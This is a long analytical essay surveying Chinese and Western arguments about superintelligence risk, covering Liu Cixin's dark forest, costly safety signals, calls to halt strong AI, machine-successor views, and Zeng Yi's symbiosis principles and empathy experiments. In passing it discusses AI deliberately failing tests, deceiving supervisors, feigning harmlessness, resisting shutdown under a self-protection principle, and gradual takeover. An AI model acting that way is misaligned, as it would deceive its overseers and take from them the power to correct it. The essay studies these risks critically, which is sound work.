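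Liu does not seem to expect a war with AI. In his 2018 talk he said that control by AI might already have quietly begun. He compared it to wheat, drawing on Harari's suggestion in *Sapiens* that wheat domesticated people. Farmers water wheat, weed it and spread it around the world, so in a sense it controls them, though they don't notice. Wheat has no intentions, so this kind of control can arise without self-awareness or hostility, as long as people can no longer manage without the thing they look after.

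Liu also said that people worried about the wrong future. If AI took their jobs and they rioted and smashed computers, society would at least go on, because such things have happened many times before. He was more afraid that people would adapt successfully, share the wealth and let machines do nearly everything.

He returned to the subject in a forum discussion in March 2026, which Mi, Liu and colleagues published as *现实的引力与想象的边界* (The Pull of Reality and the Limits of Imagination). He said people would hand over minor tasks first, then important decisions, and that the process would be irreversible. An AI might return power if people asked, but by then they might not want it or be able to use it. He added that the "subject" of civilization would have changed, using the term on which Zhao bases his account of superintelligence. He had become less certain about the two futures for work, and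 thought it hard to judge which was the dangerous one.

The chair, investor Mi Lei, suggested carbon and silicon life could merge. Liu thought people were probably comforting themselves with this idea. He compared AI to an express train that passes in an instant and keeps gaining speed. In his view, once machines were far ahead, adding a little human intelligence to theirs would make hardly any difference.

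Mi also asked how Liu would write powerful AI into the trilogy. Liu instead discussed a different story, *The Wandering Earth*, in which people push the planet away from a dying sun. He said that if he wrote it now, they could upload themselves to a small machine and escape in that. He did not apply the dark forest to AI, although the question gave him a clear opportunity. This is weak evidence that he rejects the analogy, but he clearly fears something else, a gradual loss of control that can happen without anyone attacking.

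### A safety notice for machines

In *Death's End*, the last volume of the trilogy, people look for a "cosmic safety notice" that would convince unseen observers that humanity is harmless. *Sophons, Wallfacers, Swordholders, and the Cosmic Safety Notice* (Whitman Cobb, 2021) treats this as one of four strategies in the novels. Because anyone can send a message, the only convincing notice is to slow down light around the solar system so that nothing inside can ever leave. Observers could see from far away that humanity was confined.

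Economists call this a costly signal. In Ou's version, it distinguishes friendly senders from hostile ones if a friendly sender thinks being trusted is worth the sacrifice and a hostile one does not. Self-imprisonment meets this condition fairly well, because a civilization that planned to conquer its neighbours would not lock itself in.

An AI could offer something similar by accepting permanent limits on its computing power and network access. That would be better evidence than a promise, provided the AI could not remove the limits later and had left no copy of itself elsewhere. The second condition would be hard to check because software is easy to copy. People would find it even harder to reassure the AI. The obvious way to prove that they would never switch it off is to give up the switch, and few would want to do that before they trusted it. Zhao's self-destruct device would have the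 opposite effect, because the AI would know that a change of mind meant its destruction.

Zhao reportedly wrote an essay on the worst possible world and the problem of the "safety declaration", though this is unconfirmed. The topic would suit him, since he called the present world Hobbesian in *Can This Ancient Chinese Philosophy Save Us from Global Chaos?* His way out of such a world is tianxia, which requires a common institution, and a safety declaration is for those who cannot set one up.

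### Borrowings in China and the West

In China the dark forest has been more a metaphor for business than a theory of AI. Liu recalled in *The Worst of All Possible Universes* (2014) that internet entrepreneurs applied it to the cutthroat competition among Chinese web companies. The metaphor is loose because companies can sign contracts and sue each other.

Several Chinese writers on AI have taken a different idea from the trilogy. Liu's invaders, the Trisolarans, cannot hide their thoughts from one another. The Fudan philosopher Xu Yingjin (2023), in *ChatGPT 时代我们的"脸面"何在* (Where Is Our "Face" in the Age of ChatGPT?), compares these transparent minds with ChatGPT, whose makers removed the names of the people who supplied its knowledge. He thinks both threaten research because scientists work partly for reputation. Wu Zhongliang (2024), in *"三体文明"的两个特点* (Two Features of "Trisolaran Civilization"),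 by contrast, connects the Trisolarans' advanced science with their open thoughts and suggests that some form of AI could help such openness develop.

Ou took up the same theme in March 2026 in *The Paradox of Wall-Facers and Transparent Minds in the LLM Era*. The Wallfacers are characters in the trilogy who must keep their plans entirely in their heads because the invaders can observe everything else. If people could read an AI's thoughts as easily as Trisolarans read each other's, the chain of suspicion would be much shorter on the human side, which would remove one of the premises that the dark forest argument needs.

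At the 2026 forum, Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the security company 360, was asked about the most science-fictional thing that might happen. He imagined ten billion AI agents forming a society, with identities and ways of communicating, and called them a new species. Liu's dark forest reasoning would presumably lead to an attack on such a species, but Zhou expected people and agents to end up living in peace. He gave no argument for this.

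Western writers have mostly applied the dark forest idea to the internet. Yancey Strickler, a founder of Kickstarter, wrote in 2019 that people were retreating into private channels to escape trolls and advertisers. The designer Maggie Appleton extended the idea to generative AI in 2023. She expected machine-written text to flood the public web, and asked how people could prove that they were human. Such proof would be a small version of the safety notice. The internet version of the argument concerns hiding rather than attacking.

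Western arguments about war between humans and AI need not rely on Liu's chain of suspicion. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argued that people and AI systems with conflicting goals would by default be in a prisoner's dilemma. Each side would do best to disempower or destroy the other, whatever the other did, so it would attack even if it were certain of the other's restraint.

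Some readers reject the dark forest argument even for aliens. The economics writer Noah Smith enjoyed the novels but titled his review *The Dark Forest hypothesis is absurd* (2024).

### Hobbes, a burglar and earlier science fiction

The oldest clear precedent for the argument is in Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651). Hobbes argued that without a common power to keep the peace, even modest people have reason to attack first, because they cannot tell which of their neighbours are ambitious. Ou compares the two arguments point by point and finds the same structure. But Hobbes's people can escape this danger by setting up a sovereign, whereas Liu's civilizations are too far apart to do so. People and machines share a planet, so their situation is closer to Hobbes's than to Liu's.

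The American economist Thomas Schelling described the chain of suspicion in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), in a chapter on the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. In his example, a man goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to. Schelling was writing about nuclear weapons and wanted to know how each side could reassure the other.

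Science fiction writers had set the same problem in space even earlier. In Murray Leinster's story "First Contact" (1945), a human ship and an alien ship meet far from home. Neither crew dares to leave, in case the other follows it back to its planet, until they agree to exchange ships. In 1963 Fred Saberhagen began writing about "berserkers", robot warships that outlive their makers and keep destroying life wherever they find it. Charles Pellegrino and George Zebrowski came closest to Liu in *The Killing Star* (1995), in which aliens devastate the earth because humans might one day do the same to them. Like Liu, Pellegrino and Zebrowski state laws of alien behaviour, including that a species will put its own survival first and assume that others will do the same.

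Liu may not have read any of these books. He acknowledges that Western influence on Chinese science fiction became more apparent in the 1980s, but that doesn't connect him with a particular author. He adds the axioms and the combination of slow messages with sudden technological growth. That combination explains why even a weak civilization would be worth destroying.

Liu does not trace the argument to Chinese experience. When the Canadian novelist Robert Sawyer attributed the trilogy's grim universe to China's history, Liu disagreed, pointing out in *The Worst of All Possible Universes* that aliens in earlier Chinese science fiction were mostly friends or patient teachers. He drew his own comparison with the indigenous peoples of Canada before the Europeans arrived. In the American edition of *The Three-Body Problem*, quoted in Discover's *China's Dark Forest Answer to Star Wars Optimism*,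 he similarly wrote that people have destroyed other civilizations on earth by war and disease, yet expect those among the stars to be kind.

Scholars disagree about how Chinese the trilogy's strategic thinking is. Whitman Cobb finds that its four strategies differ systematically from Western thought. Callahan (2023), in *China's Global Strategy as Science Fiction*, thinks Chinese science fiction is now a better guide to the country's global strategy than official documents. But *The 'Three-Body Problem', the Imperative of Survival*, an essay in the Made in China Journal, notes that Liu's "cosmic sociology" closely resembles neorealism, a largely American theory in which states fear each other because no authority stands above them. The comparison with neorealism is the most convincing for the dark forest argument itself, because fear without a common authority was a familiar Western theme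 long before 2008. Whitman Cobb may still be right about the trilogy's more elaborate stratagems.

The dependence test removes little here, because Liu's axioms contain no Confucian, Daoist, Buddhist or Marxist premise. Tianxia, the world without outsiders that Zhao wants, is nearly the opposite of Liu's dark forest, where everyone is an outsider.

Omohundro's paper on the basic drives of AI appeared in 2008, the same year as Liu's novel. Liu is unlikely to have used the paper, and Omohundro is just as unlikely to have used a Chinese novel that had no English edition until 2015. This is good evidence that neither borrowed from the other, but it does not show that Liu's argument is Chinese in origin, because both men could have drawn on older ideas about evolution and competition.

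Omohundro's and Liu's arguments also differ. Omohundro reasoned that having goals would lead an agent to protect itself and seek resources, while Liu took survival and expansion as axioms. Liu's civilizations destroy each other because they cannot trust one another, whereas Omohundro's machine could endanger even people who trusted it completely, if it needed something they had.

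## Whether machines that surpass humans should be built

Unlike Liu Cixin's civilizations, which cannot choose their neighbours, people can still choose whether to build a superintelligence. *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* (Zeng and Sun, 2023) surveyed opinion in China on whether strong AI is possible and, separately, whether anyone should build it. "Strong AI" usually means a machine that could do any intellectual work a person can and would set its own goals. Some writers also require it to be conscious.

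### Huang Tiejun's superbrain

Huang Tiejun's 2015 article found no fundamental barrier to a machine "superbrain". *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* lists the four things he expected to drive progress:

1. Engineers would reproduce the functions of the human brain, physically or in a simulation.
2. Machines would have more and more data to learn from.
3. Electronic devices are better than the brain's own components.
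4. Machines could run without stopping, cooperate in any number and improve themselves recursively.

The first driver gives the best reason to think a superbrain is possible. The brain is a physical object, so some arrangement of matter can produce human intelligence, and nobody has shown that only living cells can do it. But an exact copy of a brain would be no cleverer than the original. The third driver would go beyond copying, because the same brain running a thousand times faster would do a year's thinking in about nine hours. The fourth driver includes Good's intelligence explosion, and both have the same weakness, which is that improvements may become harder to find.

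Some computer scientists disliked forecasts of this kind. In June 2015 William Wang, then at Carnegie Mellon University, asked whether the theory of a technological singularity was science or junk. He was responding to an essay by the American blogger Tim Urban that had spread on WeChat in translation, and complained that its hand-drawn charts had no real data behind them. Huang's dates are open to a similar criticism, because he extrapolated from exponential trends in technology, and growth in computing speed does not establish how much computing a mind needs. His claim that a superbrain is possible does not depend on the dates.

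Huang's prediction that the question would be settled by 2025 was about half right. By the end of that year, language models had more general knowledge than any one person and had solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level. But researchers still disagreed about whether machines would surpass people at nearly everything. Progress had come largely from his second driver, mostly in the form of text, and hardly at all from copying the brain. His estimate of when machines would have general human ability has barely changed. In 2015 he expected this around 2045, and in 2024 he expected it in twenty years.

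Huang hoped that a superbrain would be less narrow-minded than people, and that humans would escape the limits of their bodies and merge into its evolution. He admitted that people might meet devils instead of angels, and none of his four drivers makes the good outcome more likely. A faithful copy of a human brain would presumably be narrow-minded too, and a machine built another way could have any outlook, as the orthogonality thesis implies.

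Huang has since paid more attention to the dangers. *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), which he co-wrote, traces the risks to uninterpretable models, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and uncontrollable machine consciousness. It calls for strict limits on a machine's basic values and proposes "motivation selection", a term Bostrom used earlier in *Superintelligence*.

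Huang signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause, but in mid-2025 he said that people should build a stronger shield rather than blunt a spear because it is too sharp. In a story by the philosopher Han Fei, a merchant boasts that his spear can pierce anything and his shield can stop anything, but he cannot say what would happen if the spear struck the shield. Huang has a similar problem, because defences against AI would have to stop a system that kept improving itself. He could reply that weaker AI systems might help to build those defences.

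The same blog essay describes two other views on control. Zhou Bowen proposes a "45-degree law", under which safety and capability should advance equally, so that a graph of one against the other rises at 45 degrees. The rule is sensible for dividing attention, but the angle depends on the units used, and there is no unit of safety. Zhang Bo thinks machines cannot become intelligent without some freedom and initiative, so their makers cannot expect complete obedience.

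### Zhou Zhihua's case against strong AI

Zhou Zhihua, a machine-learning researcher at Nanjing University, opposed research on strong AI in a short essay, *关于强人工智能* (On Strong AI, 2018). By strong AI he meant a machine that has a mind and consciousness and acts on its own intentions.

His technical ground was that mainstream researchers had never been working towards such a machine, and that progress with existing techniques would not produce one automatically. His moral ground was that nobody should attempt it even if it were possible, because the machine would threaten human survival. Together, these grounds imply that anyone trying to build one is wasting their time if they do not expect to succeed, and should stop if they do.

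Zhou's technical argument is now weaker in one respect, because several leading companies name human-level AI or superintelligence as their goal. Language models have also developed abilities that their makers did not specifically train, so a field might reach strong AI without aiming at it. Zhou could reply that none of these abilities amounts to consciousness, but then his moral argument would apply only to conscious machines. It would not rule out Bostrom's sand-counting machine, which need not be conscious.

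Western writers have called for prohibitions on several grounds. In *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000), Bill Joy, a founder of Sun Microsystems, asked scientists to give up some research on robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology, because self-replicating inventions could destroy humanity. In 2021 the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger proposed a moratorium until 2050 on research that risks creating artificial consciousness, because the machines might suffer. Zhou, like Metzinger, objects to creating conscious machines, but he does so because of the danger to people, which was also Joy's concern.

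The October 2025 statement, which Zeng Yi later took up, instead calls for a prohibition based on capability. It would prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public strongly supports it. The prohibition would therefore cover the sand counter, and could one day end. Zhou's moral objection would be harder to satisfy, because a conscious machine would still have its own intentions however much safety research was done.

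### Jiang Xiaoyuan's tiger

In the July 2017 debate printed in Wenhui Bao, Jiang Xiaoyuan, a historian of science at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, argued for stopping AI development early. He first questioned AI experts' promise that new jobs will replace the old ones. The same experts say that AI will be able to do more than 90% of all work, and Jiang asked whether that 90% included the new jobs. He expected mass unemployment to make society permanently unstable, and thought that AI might eventually destroy humanity.

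Lin Longnian, a brain scientist, replied that there was a 50% chance that people would destroy the machines instead. Jiang asked why, in that case, anyone would build them. He compared the developers to people who raise a tiger and tell themselves it is still small, and said that people must stop some technologies at the source.

The tiger comes from an old Chinese proverb. Bostrom opened *Superintelligence* with a similar fable, in which sparrows decide to bring an owl into their nest before learning how to tame one. Jiang's argument depends on the premise that stopping is easier early than late, and does not need the tiger. In 2015 he had cited forecasts that machines would take two to thirty years to go from human-level to superhuman ability, and two years would leave little time to react.

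Wei Hui, a computer scientist at Fudan University, replied that as long as a risk is small or controllable, researchers think mainly about whether they can make the technology work. His example was giving every traffic light a web address so that a driverless car could look up whether the light was red. Anyone who hacked the site could cause a crash, but a designer who had never tried the idea would still want to try it.

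Lin argued that American and British scientists would continue even if China stopped, and that China would then be as weak as it was a century ago, when stronger countries could attack it. Jiang largely conceded this. He classed AI among the disputed technologies that China cannot now avoid, and said that China should approach military AI in the same spirit as it had built nuclear weapons and satellites.

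Some invented figures show how far Lin's argument goes. Suppose any country's superintelligence has a 50% chance of destroying humanity, and there is a 90% chance that another country will build one if China does not. If China abstains, the risk falls only from 50% to

0.9 × 50% = 45%.

If China alone abstained, it would give up a great deal to remove five percentage points of risk. But the risk would be zero if every country abstained, so the same figures are a strong reason to seek an agreement. Chinese history may explain why Lin feels the danger of falling behind so strongly, but his reasoning doesn't depend on that history, and Americans make the same argument about China.

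Wei suggested a law, like those on cloning, that would require researchers to stop once they began to simulate consciousness. Lin, however, expected conscious robots to become a major field that every country would invest in. Even if countries agreed to Wei's limit, they would have trouble telling when someone had crossed it, since Jiang and Liu Cixin both thought an AI might fail the Turing test on purpose.

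When an audience member asked whether people and machines could evolve together, Jiang called their merger a gentle way of wiping people out. He explained that people know who they are through their memories, and might no longer know if someone could implant new ones. Wenhui Bao (2017) also reported that Lin was optimistic because humanity has survived its weapons of mass destruction so far, and because past extinctions came from changes in the environment rather than from a species' own actions. These reasons are not very reassuring, since a superintelligence would be a drastic change in people's environment, and humanity could only look back on its record if it had survived.

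### Zhai Zhenming on machines as descendants

Zhai Zhenming, a philosopher at Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou, thought people were wrong to fear even a machine that replaced them. Zhai and Peng defended this view in their 2016 essay *How "Strong AI" Will Change the World*, and the argument has five steps:

1. Machines that do not use quantum mechanics cannot be conscious, so they remain tools, however able they become.
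2. A true strong AI would be self-aware and would be a person in the same sense as a human being.
3. It should therefore have the same rights, moral standing and dignity as people.
4. People who create such a being without designing its individual character are having children by a new method.
5. When descendants take the place of their ancestors, humanity has evolved and has not suffered a disaster.

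They add that even a revolt would be one more conquest of one group of people by another, and not the end of humanity.

The quantum premise is the least convincing. Zhai and Peng suggest that entanglement, in which measurements on distant particles agree more closely than classical physics allows, could help to show whether another being is conscious. But entanglement alone cannot send a message, and a correlation between measurements is not evidence of experience. The physicist Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that the relevant quantum states in the brain would last less than a trillionth of a second, while a neuron takes about a thousandth of a second to fire. The later steps do not need quantum mechanics, however, because a machine that was conscious for any reason would be hard to treat as a mere tool.

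AI companies do not meet the condition in the fourth step, because they deliberately train a character into their systems, and alignment requires them to do so. An aligned superintelligence might therefore not count as a child, and one that did count might have values its makers never chose. Zhai could relax the condition, since parents also shape their children's characters, and treat alignment as a kind of upbringing. But parents are partly responsible for how their children behave, so this would weaken his case for accepting whatever the machines decided.

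The comparison with conquest is weaker. The Spanish conquest of the Americas did not end humanity, but it was a catastrophe for the people who lived there. Thinking of machines as relatives would not comfort someone who is afraid of being killed by one.

### Han Shuifa on directing human evolution

Han Shuifa thinks the gloomy forecasts tacitly assume that machines will keep improving while humans stay as they are. He doesn't expect people to be left behind, because he expects them to change themselves through gene editing, implants and brain-computer interfaces. He also thinks competition from artificial agents would push humans to evolve faster, as human inventions have done before.

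Han supports this with a thought experiment. Suppose the earliest modern humans had shared today's worries and refused to cook food, build houses or wear clothes, because each would change their bodies, destroy their culture or make them unequal. If they had succeeded, nobody would now have a civilization to defend. The biology is doubtful, since human ancestors were probably cooking before modern humans appeared, but the objection doesn't undermine Han's main point that people who regard the present human condition as final are usually grateful that their ancestors didn't see their own condition that way.

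But fire never competed with the people who cooked with it. Humans would also have to change fast enough to keep up with the machines. Carl Shulman and Bostrom estimated in 2014 that choosing the best of ten embryos might raise a child's IQ by about 11.5 points, but the child would still need about twenty years to grow up. Han himself mentions AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go from the rules alone and within three days overtook the program that had beaten Lee Sedol.

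Han could answer that implants will improve people faster than genetic changes. He also argues that every advance in AI so far has come from human creativity, so if people stopped improving, AI would too. That was a fair description of AI in 2019, but his argument assumes that machines will never do the research themselves. If Huang is right about the fourth driver, this assumption fails when superintelligence becomes possible.

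Han recognizes that implants would have drawbacks. Someone could control a connected brain through a hidden back door. One body could switch between several sets of memories, and several people could share a single set, so he thinks that present ideas of personal identity and free will would no longer hold. Jiang calls much the same prospect extinction. Han can call it evolution because he thinks human nature has never been fixed, but that does not show that a particular person would survive having their memories replaced.

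In *From A Man-Machine Relationship to Inter Human Relations*, Cheng (2019) agrees with Han that humans might evolve further to avoid elimination. Cheng's other options are fusing with machines and living alongside them, which resembles the mixed society that Wang and Ma defend. Unlike Han, who wants to preserve humanity's high position, Cheng denies that human supremacy is self-evident.

Han quotes the *Book of Changes* to show that the Chinese word for humanism (人文) has always implied change. The quotation is ornamental by the dependence test, because his thought experiment supports the same conclusion without it. He also suggests that centuries of Christianity accustomed people in the West to expect a definite final outcome, so they now find an open future frightening. Jiang and Zhou Zhihua are just as worried, which counts against this explanation.

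### Whether replacement would be a loss

Suppose people gradually stop having children, the last of them die comfortably in old age, and machines carry on. If the machines felt nothing, the loss would still be enormous, because nobody would be there to enjoy any new discoveries or symphonies they might produce. Zhai could agree, since he accepts only conscious machines as descendants. This condition makes his view less reckless than it first sounds, but nobody knows how to judge whether a machine is conscious. If people mistook convincing machines for conscious ones, they would bring about the same loss.

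If the machines were conscious, it is much less clear that the change would be a loss. Neanderthals died out about 40,000 years ago, and few people today regret it, but those people belong to the species that replaced them. The English philosopher Bernard Williams argued in "The Human Prejudice" (2006) that people may be loyal to humanity without first justifying that loyalty from the point of view of the universe, because the universe has no point of view. Zhai and Peng regard such loyalty as a personal sentiment that people mistake for a valid judgement of value. They want judgements that anyone could accept, which is a Kantian requirement.

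Western advocates of machine successors had made similar arguments earlier. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec described intelligent machines as humanity's offspring, who would go off to seek their fortunes while their aged parents faded away. He thought little need be lost, because the machines could preserve nearly everything about their makers. For Moravec, inheritance mainly means carrying on human knowledge and culture, while for Zhai it requires a conscious person. Zhai and Peng quote Moravec in a note, but only about the inflated promises early AI researchers made to their funders. They may have known his argument about successors or reached their own independently.

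Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, brought the idea to China in a talk called "AI Succession" at a Shanghai conference in 2023. He has since given four reasons to expect succession: humanity has no common view of how the world should be run, researchers will work out how intelligence works, they will not stop at the human level, and over time the most intelligent beings will gain the most power. These reasons support the prediction that succession will happen, but they don't show that it would be good. People could also change the first condition, the lack of a common view, and Zhao's tianxia is a proposal for doing so.

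Descent matters a great deal in Confucian ethics, and Mencius called having no descendants the worst of three ways to fail one's parents. Chinese families without sons often adopted an heir, usually from the same lineage, to continue the sacrifices to their ancestors. Someone could argue from this custom that a machine that honoured its human ancestors would be a proper heir. Zhai and Peng do not make that argument, and the Confucian premise that children owe their parents respect and support would undermine their conclusion. Machines that overthrew humanity would have failed badly as descendants, so their victory could not be just another stage in the family's history.

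In the Shanghai debate, the sociologist Yu Hai said that existence is the highest principle for human society and quoted the *Book of Changes*, which calls giving life the great virtue of heaven and earth (天地之大德曰生). An AI that ended humanity would violate this principle. But his conclusion already follows from the claim that human existence comes first, and the quotation only weakly supports that claim. It praises giving life in general, so Zhai could quote it in favour of machine descendants if they counted as alive.

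## Zeng Yi's proposal for symbiosis between humans and AI

Unlike Zhai Zhenming, who could accept machines that replaced humanity, Zeng Yi wants people and machines to coexist in a lasting way that benefits both. He calls this symbiosis (共生) and thinks both sides would have to change to make it possible.

### From harmony to co-alignment

Zeng was the lead drafter of the *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* (2019), which encouraged continuous research on the risks of superintelligence. He proposed his own goal, "Harmonious AI", in *Building Ethical AI for the Human-AI Symbiotic Society*, a set of slides from November 2020. He traced harmony to Confucius, to the Japanese ideal of *wa*, and to Ubuntu, an African philosophy in which a person exists through other people. He thought AI could become a tool, a partner or an enemy. He associated the fear that AI will become an enemy with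 most Western countries, though the Chinese thinkers Zhao Tingyang and Jiang Xiaoyuan share it.

One of his examples was a food delivery system that held every rider to the pace of the fastest and fined those who were late. Riders broke traffic rules to keep up, and some risked their lives. Zeng complained that the software did not know what it means to kill a person. He concluded that a machine has to understand what it is doing, and in most of his later work he tries to give machines that understanding.

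In *Principles on Symbiosis for Natural Life and Living AI*, Zeng, Lu and Sun (2023) turned harmony into a list of duties for an imagined society with at least nine forms of life. Three are natural (humans, other animals, and plants). The others are people with implants, digital copies of people, artificial animals, artificial plants, superintelligence, and artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match humans in every cognitive ability. They count AGI and superintelligence as alive by definition, and today's AI as lifeless.

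Zeng's later, undated slides, *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI*, add that human values must adapt as well. Zeng thinks this is harder than aligning AI, because human minds change more slowly than a self-improving AI can. In their 2025 paper, Zeng and colleagues named the two-sided process "super co-alignment".

### Duties for humans, for AI and for both

The 2023 list contains 22 principles.

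| Who must follow them | Principles |
|---|---|
| AGI and superintelligence | Nature-inspired humanization; artificial consciousness; artificial emotion; empathy and altruism; safety; respect for privacy; avoiding bias and misunderstanding of humans; enabling human transformation; common morality and ethics; constraint mechanisms; existence protection |
| Humans | Respect for life; empathy; respect for AI's privacy; avoiding bias and discrimination; creators' responsibility; legal adaptation |
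| Both | Respecting each other's values, rights and freedom to choose; accepting different kinds and levels of intelligence; cooperating and settling conflicts; building trust; working for a lasting symbiosis |

Several of the duties assigned to AI fall to engineers, since a machine cannot choose to be conscious before it exists. Zeng, Lu and Sun want engineers to build consciousness gradually because they think a conscious system would make safer decisions, but Zhou Zhihua would forbid engineers to build it.

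Humans and AI also have unequal duties under the proposal. An AI may protect its own existence only if this does not endanger humans or other intelligent beings, and it loses that protection if a court rules against it. A court could hear the AI's side but might be far too slow, whereas Zhao's self-destruct device would act immediately, without a hearing.

Under the proposal, humans must not threaten the survival of AGI and superintelligence for humanity's own benefit, unless these pose an "extreme existential risk" to people. How much this protects AI depends on what counts as extreme. Suppose experts put the chance that a superintelligence will destroy humanity at 5%. The principle does not specify whether that is extreme. If it is, AI gets little protection, because many researchers already think the risk is about that high. If only near certainty counts, people might have to wait until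 they could no longer act. A superintelligence that knew the rule would also have a reason to avoid frightening people, which it could do either by being harmless or by seeming harmless.

### How a machine is supposed to become moral

The 2025 paper combines supervision from outside with moral development inside the machine. In order, the steps are:

1. **Oversight.** Automated tools look for places where the system's values differ from human ones and help to correct them, but people make the final decision and set limits that the system may never cross.
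2. **A sense of self.** The system learns to perceive its own body, remembers its experiences, and learns what its actions cause and what it is able to do.
3. **Theory of mind.** It works out what others believe, want and intend by taking their point of view.
4. **Empathy.** It responds to another's distress as if the distress were its own.
5. **Moral intuition.** It begins to avoid harm and offer help without needing a rule for each case, and later learns to reason about hard cases.
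6. **Joint revision.** Humans and AI change their values together, and the process repeats.

Each step would add an ability to a robot that looks after an old man. A sense of self would let it know that its grip can crush things, and theory of mind would let it know that he thinks his boiling soup is cool. With only these two abilities, it could either warn him or let him burn himself. It would need empathy to prefer warning him.

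Zeng and colleagues recognize that an AI could understand people without caring about them, and could use theory of mind to deceive its supervisors. *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (2024) likewise warns that an agent able to model other minds could use this ability to cooperate or to compete, depending on its objectives. Zeng's team therefore adds empathy to its proposal. It also keeps oversight, because an empathetic machine might still resolve a moral dilemma in a way people would not want.

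Human oversight and the machine's own morality are each supposed to make up for the other's failures. But Zeng and his colleagues also argue that oversight will fail once a system is much more intelligent than its supervisors, and from then on its morality would have to work almost unaided. They therefore emphasize early training, comparing present AI to a child who should learn empathy while adults are still in charge. On this analogy, a system that retains those lessons will remember being weak after it becomes powerful.

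They support this with Bostrom's comparison with gorillas, replying that gorillas had no effective way to shape human behaviour, whereas people can shape a superintelligence before it becomes powerful. That difference is real and gives people a reason to try. But the comparison is also evidence against the plan. Humans have all the abilities the plan would give a machine (a sense of self, theory of mind, empathy and moral intuition), and they have still hunted gorillas and cleared their forests until every gorilla species was critically endangered. A superintelligence with the same abilities might therefore leave humanity in much the same position.

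Zeng could answer that a superintelligence would be kinder than people. In 2023 he and his co-authors argued that it would probably surpass humans in empathy and altruism because it would surpass them in every cognitive function. This is convincing for the part of empathy that involves understanding what others think and feel. But altruism depends on what someone wants, and a skilled fraudster may understand his victims better than their friends do without wanting to help them. The orthogonality thesis implies that a superintelligence could likewise understand people perfectly and not care about them.

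Early training also faces a dilemma. Zeng and colleagues say there is no reason to expect a superintelligence to keep conventional human values, because it would be able and willing to improve on them. If so, it might also give up the empathy it learned as a "child". If Bostrom is right that a machine would protect its early goals, the empathy would last, but it would be hard for humans and the machine to revise their values together. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reports that people who expect a superintelligence to escape control think it would treat any change to its values as a disaster. Zeng's proposal needs a machine that never reconsiders its concern for others but will reconsider nearly everything else. Such a machine may be possible, since some people are like this, but nobody knows how to train one.

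### An agent that shares another agent's distress

Zeng's laboratory has tested parts of the plan in small simulations. In *Building Altruistic and Moral AI Agent with Brain-inspired Emotional Empathy Mechanisms*, Feifei Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2024) built on a model of empathy that Feng, Zeng and Lu (2022) had tried on a rescue task. They used a spiking neural network, whose artificial neurons communicate in pulses, as neurons in a brain do.

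In their first test, agent A explores a grid with dangerous squares. When it gets into danger, its "negative emotion" neurons fire and its colour changes from green to red, so the network learns to connect the two. Later, when A sees agent B turn red, the same neurons fire and lower the activity of other neurons that represent dopamine, a chemical the brain uses to learn from rewards. A can restore that activity by going to a square that rescues B. But A loses 1 point with each step, and its own task, worth 10 points, is to reach another square.

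The researchers varied how strongly the emotion neurons fired. Once training had settled, A rescued B in ten of every ten rounds at 95%, five to nine at 70%, three to six at 45%, and none at 20% or below.

They then made B pretend to be in distress half the time. Over ten trials, A gave real help 124 times but was deceived 63 times, and it finished its own task in only four trials. When A also checked whether B was really in danger, the deception stopped working and A finished its task in every trial. The researchers admit that the deception was simple and that a cleverer one would be harder to detect.

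Another test used three agents and ten snowdrifts. When an agent clears a drift, all three receive 6 points, but the agent that cleared it loses 4. Each agent therefore gains more when another one clears the drift.

| Agents | Average number of drifts cleared |
|---|---|
| The new model, with high empathy | 8.5 |
| Agents that share all their rewards | 6.7 |
| Agents that dislike unequal rewards | 6.2 |
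| Empathic DQN, which imagines itself in another's place | 4.6 |
| DQN, a standard learning method with no empathy | 4.3 |
| The new model, with no empathy | 0.3 |

The last row compares the model with itself. Turning up the empathy raised the result from 0.3 to 8.5, so empathy clearly made a difference within this model. But DQN cleared about 15 times as many drifts as the model with no empathy, even though neither includes any concern for others. So the two methods must differ in other ways that affect the result, which makes the new model's lead over its rivals harder to interpret.

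When Feifei Zhao and colleagues paired agents with different levels of empathy, an agent with 75% empathy did less work if its partner had 100%. A fully empathetic partner may encourage others to take advantage of it, so people might free-ride on AI if it were fully empathetic.

The altruism in these tests came from the reward, in which the researchers gave a large weight to relieving B's distress. They were following a rule that an agent must never be indifferent to others in distress. This is a legitimate way to build a helpful machine, but it is close to imposing values from outside, which Zeng finds inadequate.

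The agents also had only one way to relieve their distress. Psychologists have found that a person upset by someone else's pain will sometimes leave instead of helping. A superintelligence could block its own distress signal, or keep everyone sedated so that nobody was ever distressed. A superintelligence trying to relieve the distress it shares with others would then act very differently from one that cared about them.

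### The boy, the vat and the grid

The second experiment is based on a story about the Song dynasty historian Sima Guang, who as a boy smashed a large water vat to save another child from drowning in it. In *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism*, Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025) put an agent on a grid of 35 squares with vats, a goal and sometimes a trapped person. The agent earns 1 point for reaching the goal and loses 0.01 for each step. The environment gives no points for saving the person or sparing a vat. An agent that walks into a vat stays stuck until the round ends, so it can learn from its own experience what being trapped is like.

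To make it care about the person, the researchers had it imagine many random goals, unrelated to its real one, and estimate how well it could achieve each of them from any position. It then asks how an action would change the prospects of someone in the other person's position. Suppose it imagines three goals, and a trapped person can achieve none of them. If smashing the vat would raise the person's prospects to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.9, the empathy score is the average gain, 0.6. A similar calculation gives a penalty for damage that reduces the agent's own future options. The total reward is

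(task reward − α × damage penalty + β × empathy score) ÷ ((α + β)/2),

where α and β set how much the damage and the other person count.

The researchers tried six layouts and averaged six runs with different random starting values. They also removed parts of the reward to see what each part did. The results for four layouts were:

| Layout and measure | Task reward only | With damage penalty | With empathy | With both |
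|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty vat on the agent's path: vats left intact | 3.8% | 99.5% | 0.7% | 99.2% |
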